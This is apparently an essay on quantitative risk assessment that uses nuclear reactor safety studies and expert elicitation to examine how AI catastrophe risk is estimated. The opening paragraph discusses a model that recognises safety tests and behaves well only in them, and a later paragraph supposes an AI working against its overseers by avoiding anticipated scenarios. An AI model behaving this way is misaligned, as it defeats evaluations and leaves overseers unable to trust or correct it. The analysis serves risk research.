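If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no harmful act, it can put an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful acts, but only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them and behaves well for that reason, the tests set no limit on how often it acts harmfully in real use. The developer often won't know how many tests the model recognized.

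### A structured search for hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. Their framework, PRA for AI, uses a classification to sample them, with five levels that run from broad categories such as "capabilities" and "domain knowledge" down to individual hazards. They designed the upper levels to be comprehensive, but offer the hazards at the bottom as examples for assessors to extend. An assessor might look up phishing in a catalog of cyberattacks, think of an AI system that writes a deceptive message for each victim, and file the hazard under knowledge of psychology.

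The most useful technique in the framework is probably "bottleneck analysis". The assessor picks one aspect of a system, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches its highest plausible level. An analyst could have done the same at Fukushima by holding the plant fixed and asking what would happen as waves got higher. At 10 meters, the water would have reached the ground around Units 1 to 4, so the analyst would have found the weakness without knowing how often such waves occur.

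Changing one aspect at a time misses harms that need several changes at once. Wisakanto and colleagues have a separate step for interactions, but it can't cover every combination, because fifty aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

A search like this can limit one sort of omission, because a reviewer can see which parts of the classification the assessors examined, and a blank entry is much easier to notice than an accident missing from an unstructured list. The search doesn't bound the probability of anything outside the classification. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for unknown risks, but the search gives no basis for choosing the buffer's size. Some of their categories overlap on purpose to make gaps less likely, but adding up overlapping hazards counts some harms twice, so the total may no longer be a lower bound.

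There is a way to get a rough idea of how much a search has missed, which software engineers have used to estimate undiscovered bugs. Two teams search separately. If one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams have found 46 hazards, so about four are probably missing. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to be true. Teams with the same training will tend to miss the same hazards, so the true number missing is probably higher. The method also doesn't show whether the missing hazards are trivial or catastrophic. But it would give a developer some evidence of how complete the list is, and closely matching lists from two teams with very different backgrounds would be more reassuring than one team's confidence.

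### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes systematically inventing catastrophes and estimating their risk. It divides events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group with insurance experience estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to its running estimate and publishes it, then the process repeats. Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

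The paper also works out what an analyst loses by skipping this. If an imagined catastrophe has frequency λ and average damage ξ, and the analyst would have noticed a share π of the risk anyway, the expected loss missing from the estimate is

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst who identifies only a quarter of that cost misses $1.5 billion a year.

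The benefit follows fairly directly from the assumptions Carpenter and colleagues make, including that errors in the estimated damage average out to zero. If the insurers instead put the frequency ten times too high, the estimate comes to $20 billion a year, and leaving the scenario out would have been much more accurate. The paper's main protection against overestimates is to keep the storytellers apart from the estimators, so that the estimators can give a vivid but far-fetched story a probability near zero. This is sensible, but there is no record of such catastrophes to show whether the estimators are skeptical enough.

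The terrorism insurance exercise, which Carpenter and colleagues take as their model, is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers had to estimate the losses from the Atlanta bomb but not its probability. Adding a probability is difficult because the chance of a bomb at that exact corner at 11 o'clock on that exact Tuesday is practically zero. To be useful in a sum, the story has to represent a class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how large that class is. Detail makes this harder, because people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

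Speculation can raise the lower bound if the estimates are reasonable, but it can't supply an upper bound. Carpenter and colleagues treat events no one has imagined as outside their model, and they warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about what is left. A round of speculation that produces nothing new could mean that the list is nearly complete or that the writers have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using diverse teams and auditing how those teams come up with scenarios.

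The stories may be more valuable as a guide to prevention. Carpenter and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes the agent in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. A government that read this story might monitor AI systems for such requests and check laboratories for the ingredients when one appears. It could do both without agreeing on a probability, much as Lewis and colleagues recommended dealing directly with the causes of shared failures.

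An AI system that works against its overseers would weaken this defense. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might avoid the scenarios people have imagined and prepared for, and choose a different one. This is hard to reconcile with their mathematics, in which catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems, but admit that secrecy would make it harder for people to share and combine what they know.

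Developers can sometimes limit the harm from accidents and attacks they haven't imagined by restricting what an AI system can reach. An AI agent that can spend at most $1,000 can't lose more than $1,000 of its owner's money through purchases, whatever leads it to buy. Similarly, a saboteur can't release more radioactive material than a reactor contains. Such restrictions work best for narrow uses with few connections to the outside world. They work badly for a system that advises millions of people, because they don't limit what those people do with the advice.

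## Uncertainty about the model itself

Even if an analysis lists every possible accident, its total probability will be wrong if it misrepresents how their causes are related. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the structure and assumptions of the calculation are right, such as whether two pumps fail independently. Collecting more failure records reduces parameter uncertainty but may not reduce model uncertainty. For example, an analyst who knows one pump's failure probability precisely might square it to estimate how often both pumps fail, but the result will be wrong if the failures are not independent.

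### How WASH-1400 entered its doubts

Rasmussen's team estimated each failure rate as a range, whereas reliability engineers usually look for the best single value. The team used ranges because the data were imprecise and the results had to apply to 100 plants whose equipment would vary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the team plotted failure rates from military, space, industrial and nuclear sources, then laid a range over the points that covered about 90% of them. The sources generally agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100, which explains the width of most ranges. People with experience in reliability work and reactor operation decided how much weight to give each point.

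The estimated probability that an emergency diesel generator fails to start ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 per attempt. The team treated these values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which two percentiles fully determine. Its median is the square root of 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.032. The top of the range is 3.2 times the median, so the error factor is 3.2.

The small plant from the first section shows what a simulation does with such ranges. A leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if two pumps, each with a failure probability of 0.01, both fail to start. Suppose the leak frequency and the two pump failure probabilities each have an error factor of 3.2. In every run, the computer draws a value for each and multiplies them. High draws for some of the numbers are usually partly offset by low draws for others, so the 90% range for the product extends only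 about seven times above and below the central figure of 1 in 10 million, from roughly 1 in 70 million to 1 in 1.4 million. If all three numbers were at the top of their ranges, the product would be about 32 times the central figure.

If one botched repair always disables both pumps, the core-melt frequency is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is about 14 times the top of the range. The range reflects only the uncertainties that the analyst entered, and every run multiplied the two pumps' failure probabilities, so more runs would not have revealed this higher frequency.

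Even uncertainty about inputs can be modeled incorrectly. If the two pumps are of the same make, they probably share one unknown failure rate, so the computer should draw that rate once and use it for both. The range then extends a factor of about 13 above and below the central estimate, instead of seven.

### The verdict on the error bands

In 1978, the outside reviewers Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the estimated probability of a core melt in WASH-1400 was too high or too low. The study had left out some shared causes of failure and perhaps some accidents, which lowered the estimate. It had also given operators almost no credit for improvising and had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, which raised it. The reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against each other.

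Lewis and colleagues were much surer that the study had understated its uncertainty. "We are certain that the error bands are understated," they wrote, though they could not say by how much. In their list of findings, they called the error bands "greatly understated". The study claimed that its results were accurate to within a factor of five. In their chapter on statistics, they concluded that five is too small, but they had too little time to work out a replacement.

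These two conclusions are compatible. Someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 70 kilograms, give or take one, may be right about the weight, but the margin is certainly too narrow.

The reviewers had little objection to several practices that critics had attacked. The study fitted a lognormal distribution to almost everything, including data that didn't look lognormal, and in some of the fits every data point lay on the same side of the curve. The reviewers thought this would rarely distort a result by more than a factor of two or three. They also defended the use of subjective probabilities, pointing out that racetrack odds are only opinions but match the results remarkably well over many races. Rasmussen's team had guessed only the probabilities of individual steps toward a core melt, not the probability of the melt itself, and engineers had experience with most of those steps. The reviewers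 made an exception for the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, with which nobody had any experience.

Their stronger objections concerned doubts that had never entered the calculation:

- The team studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. The boiling water reactor it studied had an automatic pump shutoff that cut one type of core-melt risk by a factor of ten. Many reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.
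- Some distributions rested on only a few data points, and some failure rates came from equipment that had never faced the heat and steam of a reactor accident. A curve drawn through three points looks just like one drawn through 300.
- The calculation did not carry every error through to the end. The reviewers named the uncertainty about control rods, which the geometric-mean method had hidden, as well as some ways in which the containment building could fail and the effects of radiation on health.

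The estimate of early deaths depended heavily on one fixed assumption, that people who received high doses would get careful supportive treatment. With that treatment, a dose of 510 rads kills half of them within 60 days. With minimal treatment, 340 rads kills half, and the number of early deaths is about three times as high. The reviewers thought it likely that the country would mobilize its doctors, but nobody had shown that it could, and the planning was poor. Even with supportive treatment, the estimated deaths could double or halve depending on which expert's view of the lethal dose was used.

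One error slightly raised the estimated risk instead of lowering it. The team "smoothed" its estimates by adding to the probability of each category of radioactive release 10% of the probabilities of the categories on either side. For rare releases, this addition was far larger than the original figure. The reviewers still called the smoothing "plain wrong", and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

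The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, disagreed, holding that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to an article that shares the study's name, *WASH-1400* (1981). The article also compared the study with reactor operating records and argued that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

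### Why the width matters

The error band on a core-melt figure matters even when the median is right. The median is the value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. The chance of an accident next year is given by the mean, which is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how likely each is, and so depends on how widely they are spread. WASH-1400 gave medians, and some readers mistook them for means.

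An analyst might think it equally likely that a reactor's core melts once in a million years or once in 1,000 years. The geometric mean of those two rates is about 1 in 30,000 per year. But the chance of a melt next year is half of 1 in a million plus half of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of that comes from the higher rate.

A lognormal distribution behaves in the same way. If the 95th percentile is *k* times the median, then

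σ = ln *k* / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The following table keeps the WASH-1400 median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and changes only the width. The last column shows the expected number of core melts if 100 reactors run for 30 years.

| 95th percentile | Mean per reactor-year | Expected core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the median | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 |
| 10 times the median | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 |
| 30 times the median | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 |

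Treating the median as the mean gives 0.15 expected core melts. With a factor of 30, the expected number is more than eight times as high, even though the true rate is still as likely to be below 5 × 10⁻⁵ as above it. The factor of 30 is only an illustration, but the operating record in 1978 was too short to rule out even its 95th percentile, about one melt in 670 reactor-years.

So the reviewers' complaint about the error bands also applied to the risk estimate itself. US regulators now generally compare mean estimates, rather than medians, with their guidelines.

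### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Widening the band helps with doubts that an analyst can describe, but a calculation may also contain a mistake that nobody suspects. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

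P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000.

- Contribution if the argument is sound: 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁹
- Contribution if it is flawed: 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the chance of a flaw. In their own example, Ord and colleagues assume a risk of 1 in 1,000 if there is a flaw and get a total of 1 in a million.

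Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. An estimate of 10% has room to move in both directions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly changes it. The WASH-1400 core-melt figure lies in between. If there was a 10% chance that the study was badly flawed, and a core melt in that case happened once in 1,000 reactor-years, the combined figure would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or three times the published one. The study's worst accident had 3,300 early deaths and a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor-year, and the same doubt could raise that probability by a much larger factor.

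Serious flaws are not very rare. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They sort mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat left out radioactivity, which was still undiscovered, so he put the planet's age far too low, at 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

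Their main case is a pair of particle colliders. Some people feared that collisions might create "strange matter", which could turn the Earth into more strange matter. A safety analysis for the collider at Brookhaven put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth, and anyone able to observe this must live on a planet that survived. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below 1 in a trillion per year.

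The problem is more obvious when the claimed probability is smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the argument behind that figure had a one in a million chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster in that case were also one in a million, the total probability would be about 10⁻¹², and the original figure would contribute almost nothing to it.

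### Replacing one guess with two

One objection is that the chance of a flaw and the risk if a flaw exists are also guesses, and less reliable than the estimate they replace. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values can't be obtained, and that people have very little idea of the risk in the flawed case. The table shows how much the overall risk estimate depends on these inputs when the report's own figure is 10⁻⁹.

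| Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if flawed: 10⁻³ | Risk if flawed: 10⁻⁴ | Risk if flawed: 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The results differ by a factor of about 9,000, so the formula doesn't supply a better number. It does show that anyone who accepts the report's figure must believe the two guesses multiply to well under 1 in a billion. For example, someone who allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed must also be confident that the risk would be far below 1 in a million even if it were. That confidence requires evidence from outside the report's own calculation.

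The two guesses also both depend on what counts as a flaw, which makes the formula easy to misuse. Most mistakes in a long calculation are harmless, so an analyst who counts them all will find that a flaw is likely but hardly changes the risk. Mistakes that ruin the conclusion are rarer, but the risk may be much higher if the calculation contains one. Using a retraction rate as the chance of a flaw and a worst case as the risk given a flaw would exaggerate the danger.

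Another objection is that the argument would also make dropping a pencil seem dangerous, since nobody can completely rule out that it will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. This answer works for pencils but is less helpful for a technology with a mechanism that only some experts find plausible, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed.

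The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If one argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and an independent one has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100,000. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way: any black holes would evaporate; if they didn't, they could not lose their electric charge; and if such black holes were dangerous, dense stars would not have survived. But arguments can share a faulty assumption just as pumps can share a faulty repair, so multiplying their chances of failure requires the same care.

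### Alternative models in nuclear practice

Later nuclear analysts usually examine model uncertainty through sensitivity analysis, in which they change an assumption and repeat the calculation. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study* (Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle, 1979) applied this method to WASH-1400 for two utility companies. In the two-pump plant, assuming that a tenth of pump failures are shared instead of none raises the core-melt frequency about elevenfold. That is a reason for the owner to find out how the pumps are maintained before spending money on a better estimate of how often each one fails. But a sensitivity analysis doesn't show how likely the alternative assumption is, and it only tests assumptions that somebody thought to question.

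Sometimes alternative models give estimates so far apart that the middle value means little. When molten fuel falls into water, the water may turn to steam violently enough to break the containment building. WASH-1400 estimated that this would happen in 1 core melt in 100, with a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who later studied the Zion and Indian Point plants thought the probability was at least a hundred times lower. Another study gave a middle value of 1 in 10,000 and an upper value of 1, meaning certain failure, and cautioned against using the middle value as a best estimate. The teams disagreed about what molten fuel does in water, not about a failure rate that more records could settle.

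Analysts can turn some of this disagreement into model inputs. A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a Monte Carlo simulation to vary the physical assumptions about steam explosions, including how much of the core melts, how wide the stream of molten fuel is and how much of the water mixes with it. It concluded that the combined uncertainty was still large despite substantial research. That result is more useful than a narrow range based on one team's preferred assumptions.

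NUREG-1150, the 1990 reassessment of five plants, applied this approach to whole accidents. For the Surry plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran the analysis from accident frequency to radioactive release 200 times, each time with different values for the important inputs. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally likely slices and draws one value from every slice. This way, 200 runs can cover the extremes of each input, which 200 random draws might miss.

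For earthquakes, the Commission instead kept the two rival estimates separate. At Peach Bottom, the higher estimate was about 25 times the lower, and averaging them would have hidden that most of the uncertainty came from the choice between them.

NUREG-1150 also showed both the mean and the median of each plant's core-damage frequency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution with any figure below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties in the method. Peach Bottom's figure for failures inside the plant, 4.5 in a million, was below that level. The Commission's advice was a rough, practical version of the point Ord and colleagues later made, that below some level an estimate reflects the model more than the reactor.

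Two models of the same design can still give very different answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same Westinghouse design and owner. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely. Some of the original gap may have reflected real differences between the plants, but such a large change is a reason to distrust small differences in their estimated risk.

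### What an AI risk interval covers

Ord and colleagues' argument has less force against most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If an analyst puts the risk at 10%, a flaw in the reasoning could mean it is really 1% or 50%. The argument matters more for a developer that calculates a very low risk, for instance by multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards to get one in a million.

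A risk interval for AI, like the factor of five in WASH-1400, raises the question of what kind of uncertainty it includes. Murray and colleagues, whose six-step method produced the cyberattack models, say the method should support claims such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above some level on a benchmark.

That 90% confidence applies to an average. An attack that does $20 billion of damage once every ten years has an expected damage of $2 billion a year. If every expert agreed on the attack's damage and frequency, the interval would shrink to $2 billion, even though nine years out of ten would have no damage.

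Each run of the simulation draws a set of inputs and passes them through a fixed network. Several choices stay the same in every run, so the width of the interval does not reflect uncertainty about them.

The most important is probably the missing "leak" term, which stands for ways to succeed that the analysts didn't list. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose that the listed routes give an attacker a 2% chance of success and that unlisted routes would add an independent 1% chance. The total is

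1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0298

which is about half as high again. An analyst who doesn't know the leak could at least give it a range, and the interval would then include some allowance for what is missing. Leaving it at zero amounts to certainty that there are no other routes, which nobody believes.

The number of attackers and their chance of success also vary separately, although Murray and colleagues note that better odds should attract more attackers. Suppose there are either 100 groups with a 2% success rate or 300 with a 6% rate, and both cases are equally likely. If each group tries once, the average number of successes is 10, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 8.

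The method also uses one family of curves, the beta distribution, for every quantity, much as Rasmussen's team used the lognormal. Murray and colleagues chose the beta distribution partly because it has a fixed maximum, which prevents impossible values such as a probability above 1. For a quantity without a natural limit, such as the damage from an attack, the maximum comes from fitting the curve to an expert's answers. A lognormal curve has a long upper tail, which raised the mean eightfold in the core-melt example. The choice of curve could therefore matter a good deal for estimates of catastrophic risk, and repeating the simulation with a different curve would be an easy way to check.

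Murray and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis to find which input's uncertainty contributes most to the top of the range. Jackson and colleagues, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that an inaccurate input matters less if changing it barely affects the result. They also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. They say a model can pass such tests and still misrepresent the world. For example, a calculation that wrongly treats the failures of two pumps as independent would pass, because the pumps would rank as important in every run.

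### Running several AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who increasingly agreed that the field will need several risk models rather than one, partly because different decisions need different models. The experts also discussed ensembles, which are sets of models with different assumptions whose results analysts compare or average. Similar results across the models should raise confidence, while differences show which assumptions matter most.

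Weather forecasters combine their models using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. They can check a forecast the next day. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to score a risk model against, so the weights would have to be chosen by judgment. The choice matters because one model can dominate an average. If three models put the annual probability of a disaster at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, their equally weighted average is about 1 in 3,000. Without the most pessimistic model, it is about 1 in 180,000. Readers would learn more from seeing the three results separately than from either average.

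Jackson and colleagues put more hope in rankings. Two models may differ widely about the total damage but agree that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, and that may be all a decision requires. Here is an invented example with three models of the same cyberattack, in millions of dollars a year:

| | Steps independent | Shared attacker skill | Shared skill, and attackers can switch AI systems |
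|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 30 | 600 | 600 |
| Prevented by blocking dangerous requests | 15 | 300 | 30 |
| Prevented by repairing software faster | 10 | 200 | 200 |

The two models in which attackers can't switch to another company's AI system differ by a factor of 20 in total damage, but in both, blocking requests prevents more damage than faster repairs. A developer who ran only those two might take their agreement as strong evidence for blocking. But when attackers can switch, faster repairs prevent more than six times as much damage as blocking.

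Agreement on a ranking is therefore more informative when the models differ more. Two models that use the same list of attacks, consult the same experts and assume that attackers don't adapt will tend to make the same mistakes, and a third such model would add little. An ensemble is most useful if its builders vary the assumptions they are least sure of, and ideally if separate teams build the models without seeing each other's work.

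Rankings also can't show whether a risk is below a fixed limit. If a regulator tolerated up to $100 million of expected damage a year, the AI system in the example would pass under the model with independent steps and fail under the other two. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, but that a rougher estimate may be enough to choose between safeguards.

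## Disagreement among experts

Some specialists the Atomic Energy Commission consulted for WASH-740, its 1957 accident study, refused to estimate the probability of a major accident. According to Bartel, they thought it was unknowable and that giving a number would encourage the belief that it could be estimated.

The specialists who refused to give estimates had a point, because a figure in a report looks much the same whether it comes from 10,000 pump tests or from a guess. But the Commission still needed an estimate, so it relied on the specialists who were willing to answer, and they may well have been the most confident in their own guesses. Anyone who surveys experts about an unprecedented catastrophe has the same problem, since the experts who decline may be the least confident.

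### When judgment can be trusted

Expert elicitation is meant to turn a specialist's knowledge into a probability and to record the reasons so that others can check them. It produces no new facts about the subject being assessed, such as a pump or a virus, so it depends on the specialist having relevant experience.

Lewis and colleagues trusted racetrack odds more than guesses about the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, and the main difference is probably feedback. A handicapper who gives a horse a one in five chance learns the result within minutes, and after a few hundred such horses can check whether about a fifth of them won. An engineer who puts the chance of vessel rupture at one in a million per year will never learn whether that estimate was right.

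Most questions in a risk analysis lie somewhere between these extremes. It helps to ask specialists about small steps they have seen rather than the whole accident, and to ask for comparisons. In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, Brothers (2005) examined a study in which specialists estimated how often reactors would lose cooling water through breaks. People are poor at judging very small probabilities, so the specialists estimated ratios to a given base case. An engineer may know that corrosion makes a weld ten times as likely to crack without knowing whether the final number is nearer one in a million or one in a billion. But if the base case is wrong, every estimate based on it is wrong by the same factor.

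Specialists also tend to be overconfident. Trainers demonstrate this with almanac questions, such as the length of a river. Each person gives a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten, but the ranges usually miss far more often than once in ten. Brothers doubted that analysts should correct for this by widening everyone's ranges afterward, since someone who is overconfident about rivers may be well calibrated about welds. Asking specialists how a value outside their range might come about can help instead.

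### The panels of NUREG-1150

*Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), the NRC's 1990 reassessment of five plants, used elicitation on a large scale. Its first draft, in February 1987, drew about 800 pages of comments in 55 sets, and three committees reviewed it. Most reviewers criticized how informally the project had collected expert opinion, so the NRC started that part again. A committee of the American Nuclear Society later called the first draft obsolete, and the NRC agreed that nobody should use its results.

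For the second version, the project assembled seven panels of three to ten people from industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors. The panels considered only questions that were very uncertain, were very important to the risk and had no widely accepted data. One panel estimated how much the pressure inside the containment building would rise when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel. Another estimated how much pressure the building could withstand.

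Specialists in decision analysis trained the panel members, warned them about overconfidence and gave them almanac questions for practice. Presentations of the technical evidence often took several days. The members then had one to four months to run calculations, look for more data and break each question into parts in their own way.

At a final meeting, the members explained their methods but did not discuss their numbers, because people tend to shift their views toward the group's without noticing. Each member then gave probabilities in a private interview, usually with one person trained in elicitation and another who knew the subject. The project's analysts averaged the answers with equal weights, and each member checked the record of their own judgments.

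This procedure let the members share evidence while limiting their influence on one another's final numbers. A persuasive speaker could still sway everyone while they compared methods, but preventing that is hard without also preventing them from learning from one another.

The mean core-damage frequencies for failures that start inside the plants' systems differed by a factor of 85:

| Plant | Reactor type | Core-damage accidents per million reactor-years |
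|---|---|---|
| Zion, Illinois | Pressurized water | 340 |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | Pressurized water | 57 |
| Surry, Virginia | Pressurized water | 40 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | Boiling water | 4.5 |
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi | Boiling water | 4 |

Only two of the seven panels dealt with the frequency of accidents, and operating records supplied many of the other important inputs to this table. The other five dealt with what happens after the core starts to melt, for which there were hardly any records.

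### What the reviewers still disputed

Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, which contained the findings of nine specialists chaired by Herbert Kouts. Kouts had served on Lewis's review group, and Rasmussen was one of the nine.

The Kouts committee preferred the formal panels to the usual practice of informal judgments that analysts don't always document. It still considered elicitation less defensible than a tested calculation or an experiment, and worried that the results might not be reproducible. It thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. The workload was sometimes excessive. Many members had to produce several thousand numbers, with written reasons, and are unlikely to have thought carefully about all of them.

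Several of the committee's complaints concerned particular answers:

- Zion's high figure came mostly from accidents in which the plant loses cooling water and the seals on its main coolant pumps leak. The combined distribution for seal failure had two sharp, widely separated peaks. The committee was uneasy about using opinion here at all, because an experiment could answer the question.
- In some accidents, heat may burst a large pipe and relieve the pressure before molten fuel escapes from the reactor vessel. Of the three experts on this question, only one gave a distribution. The other two wrote that the pipe would always fail if it stayed hot enough for long enough. The committee couldn't see how the project had turned those statements into a probability.
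- One panel considered how a containment building would fail if the pressure rose over hours. The project later needed an answer for pressure that rises within seconds, so its staff extended the panel's answer without asking the panel.

The last case shows a practical limit of elicitation. People change a risk model as they build it, but the experts have already answered the old question and are no longer available to answer the new one.

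The second version also changed the conclusion about the main danger at the pressurized water reactors, from early failure of the containment building to radioactivity bypassing the building, for instance through a pipe leading outside. New analysis contributed to the change as well as new panels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation. But the first draft's ranking had looked confident, and it was replaced about two years later.

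The Zion figure held up even less well. One type of accident, the loss of cooling water followed by a seal leak, made up 85% of it. The plant's owner promised a more reliable water supply, better seals and new procedures. The project's contractor told the committee that these changes could lower Zion's total to about 50 per million, close to the totals for Surry and Sequoyah.

### One expert in five

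The two earthquake figures in NUREG-1150 came from rival studies in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the hazard at sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute did the same for the utilities. Both relied heavily on expert judgment because large earthquakes are rare in the East.

The committee report that Taylor forwarded attributes most of the gap between them to ground-motion models, which estimate how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. The Institute's specialists agreed on weights for three models based on how well each fit the available data. They gave half to a model tested against nearly 600 recordings from the eastern United States, and a quarter to each of the others.

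Livermore asked five scientists to weight eight models independently and then averaged the weights. Four of the five gave no weight to a model called G16-A3. The fifth, who was its author, gave it all the weight. G16-A3 therefore received 20% of the weight in the average, which was the main reason Livermore's hazard estimates were higher and more uncertain than the Institute's.

An invented example shows how one vote can do this. Four experts think damaging shaking happens once in 100,000 years, and the fifth thinks it happens once in 1,000. The average is

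0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻³ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴

That is about 21 times the figure four of the five believe. The median is still 10⁻⁵. The real studies showed the same pattern. Their medians were reasonably consistent from site to site, but their means were far apart.

None of this shows that the fifth scientist was wrong. The Institute's consensus may have been closer to the truth, or it may have left out a view that deserved some weight. The NRC considered both methods fundamentally sound. Reporting both results was honest, but it gave plant owners two answers and no way to choose between them.

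### Representing informed opinion

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to run such studies. Robert Budnitz, another member of Lewis's review group, chaired it. In its 1997 report, the committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were in the procedures rather than the earthquake science.

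SSHAC separated roles that Livermore's method had mixed together. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator has to consider all the models, including those of rivals, and judge how much support each one deserves. An integrator takes responsibility for the final distribution, which is supposed to represent the center, body and range of the views that well-informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and a model that most specialists doubt but can't rule out stays in the distribution with a small weight.

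Under these rules, the expert who wrote G16-A3 could have defended it as a proponent, but as an evaluator would have had to say how much weight informed colleagues should give it. If all five evaluators had given it a weight of 10%, the average in the invented example would have fallen only by about half, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, because a much higher frequency dominates the average even when its weight is small. But the weight would have reflected five people's view of the evidence instead of one author's confidence.

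The procedure has four levels of effort, from one analyst reviewing the literature to a panel of evaluators who meet in several workshops. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked owners of plants in the western states to use the third level to reassess their plants' earthquake hazard.

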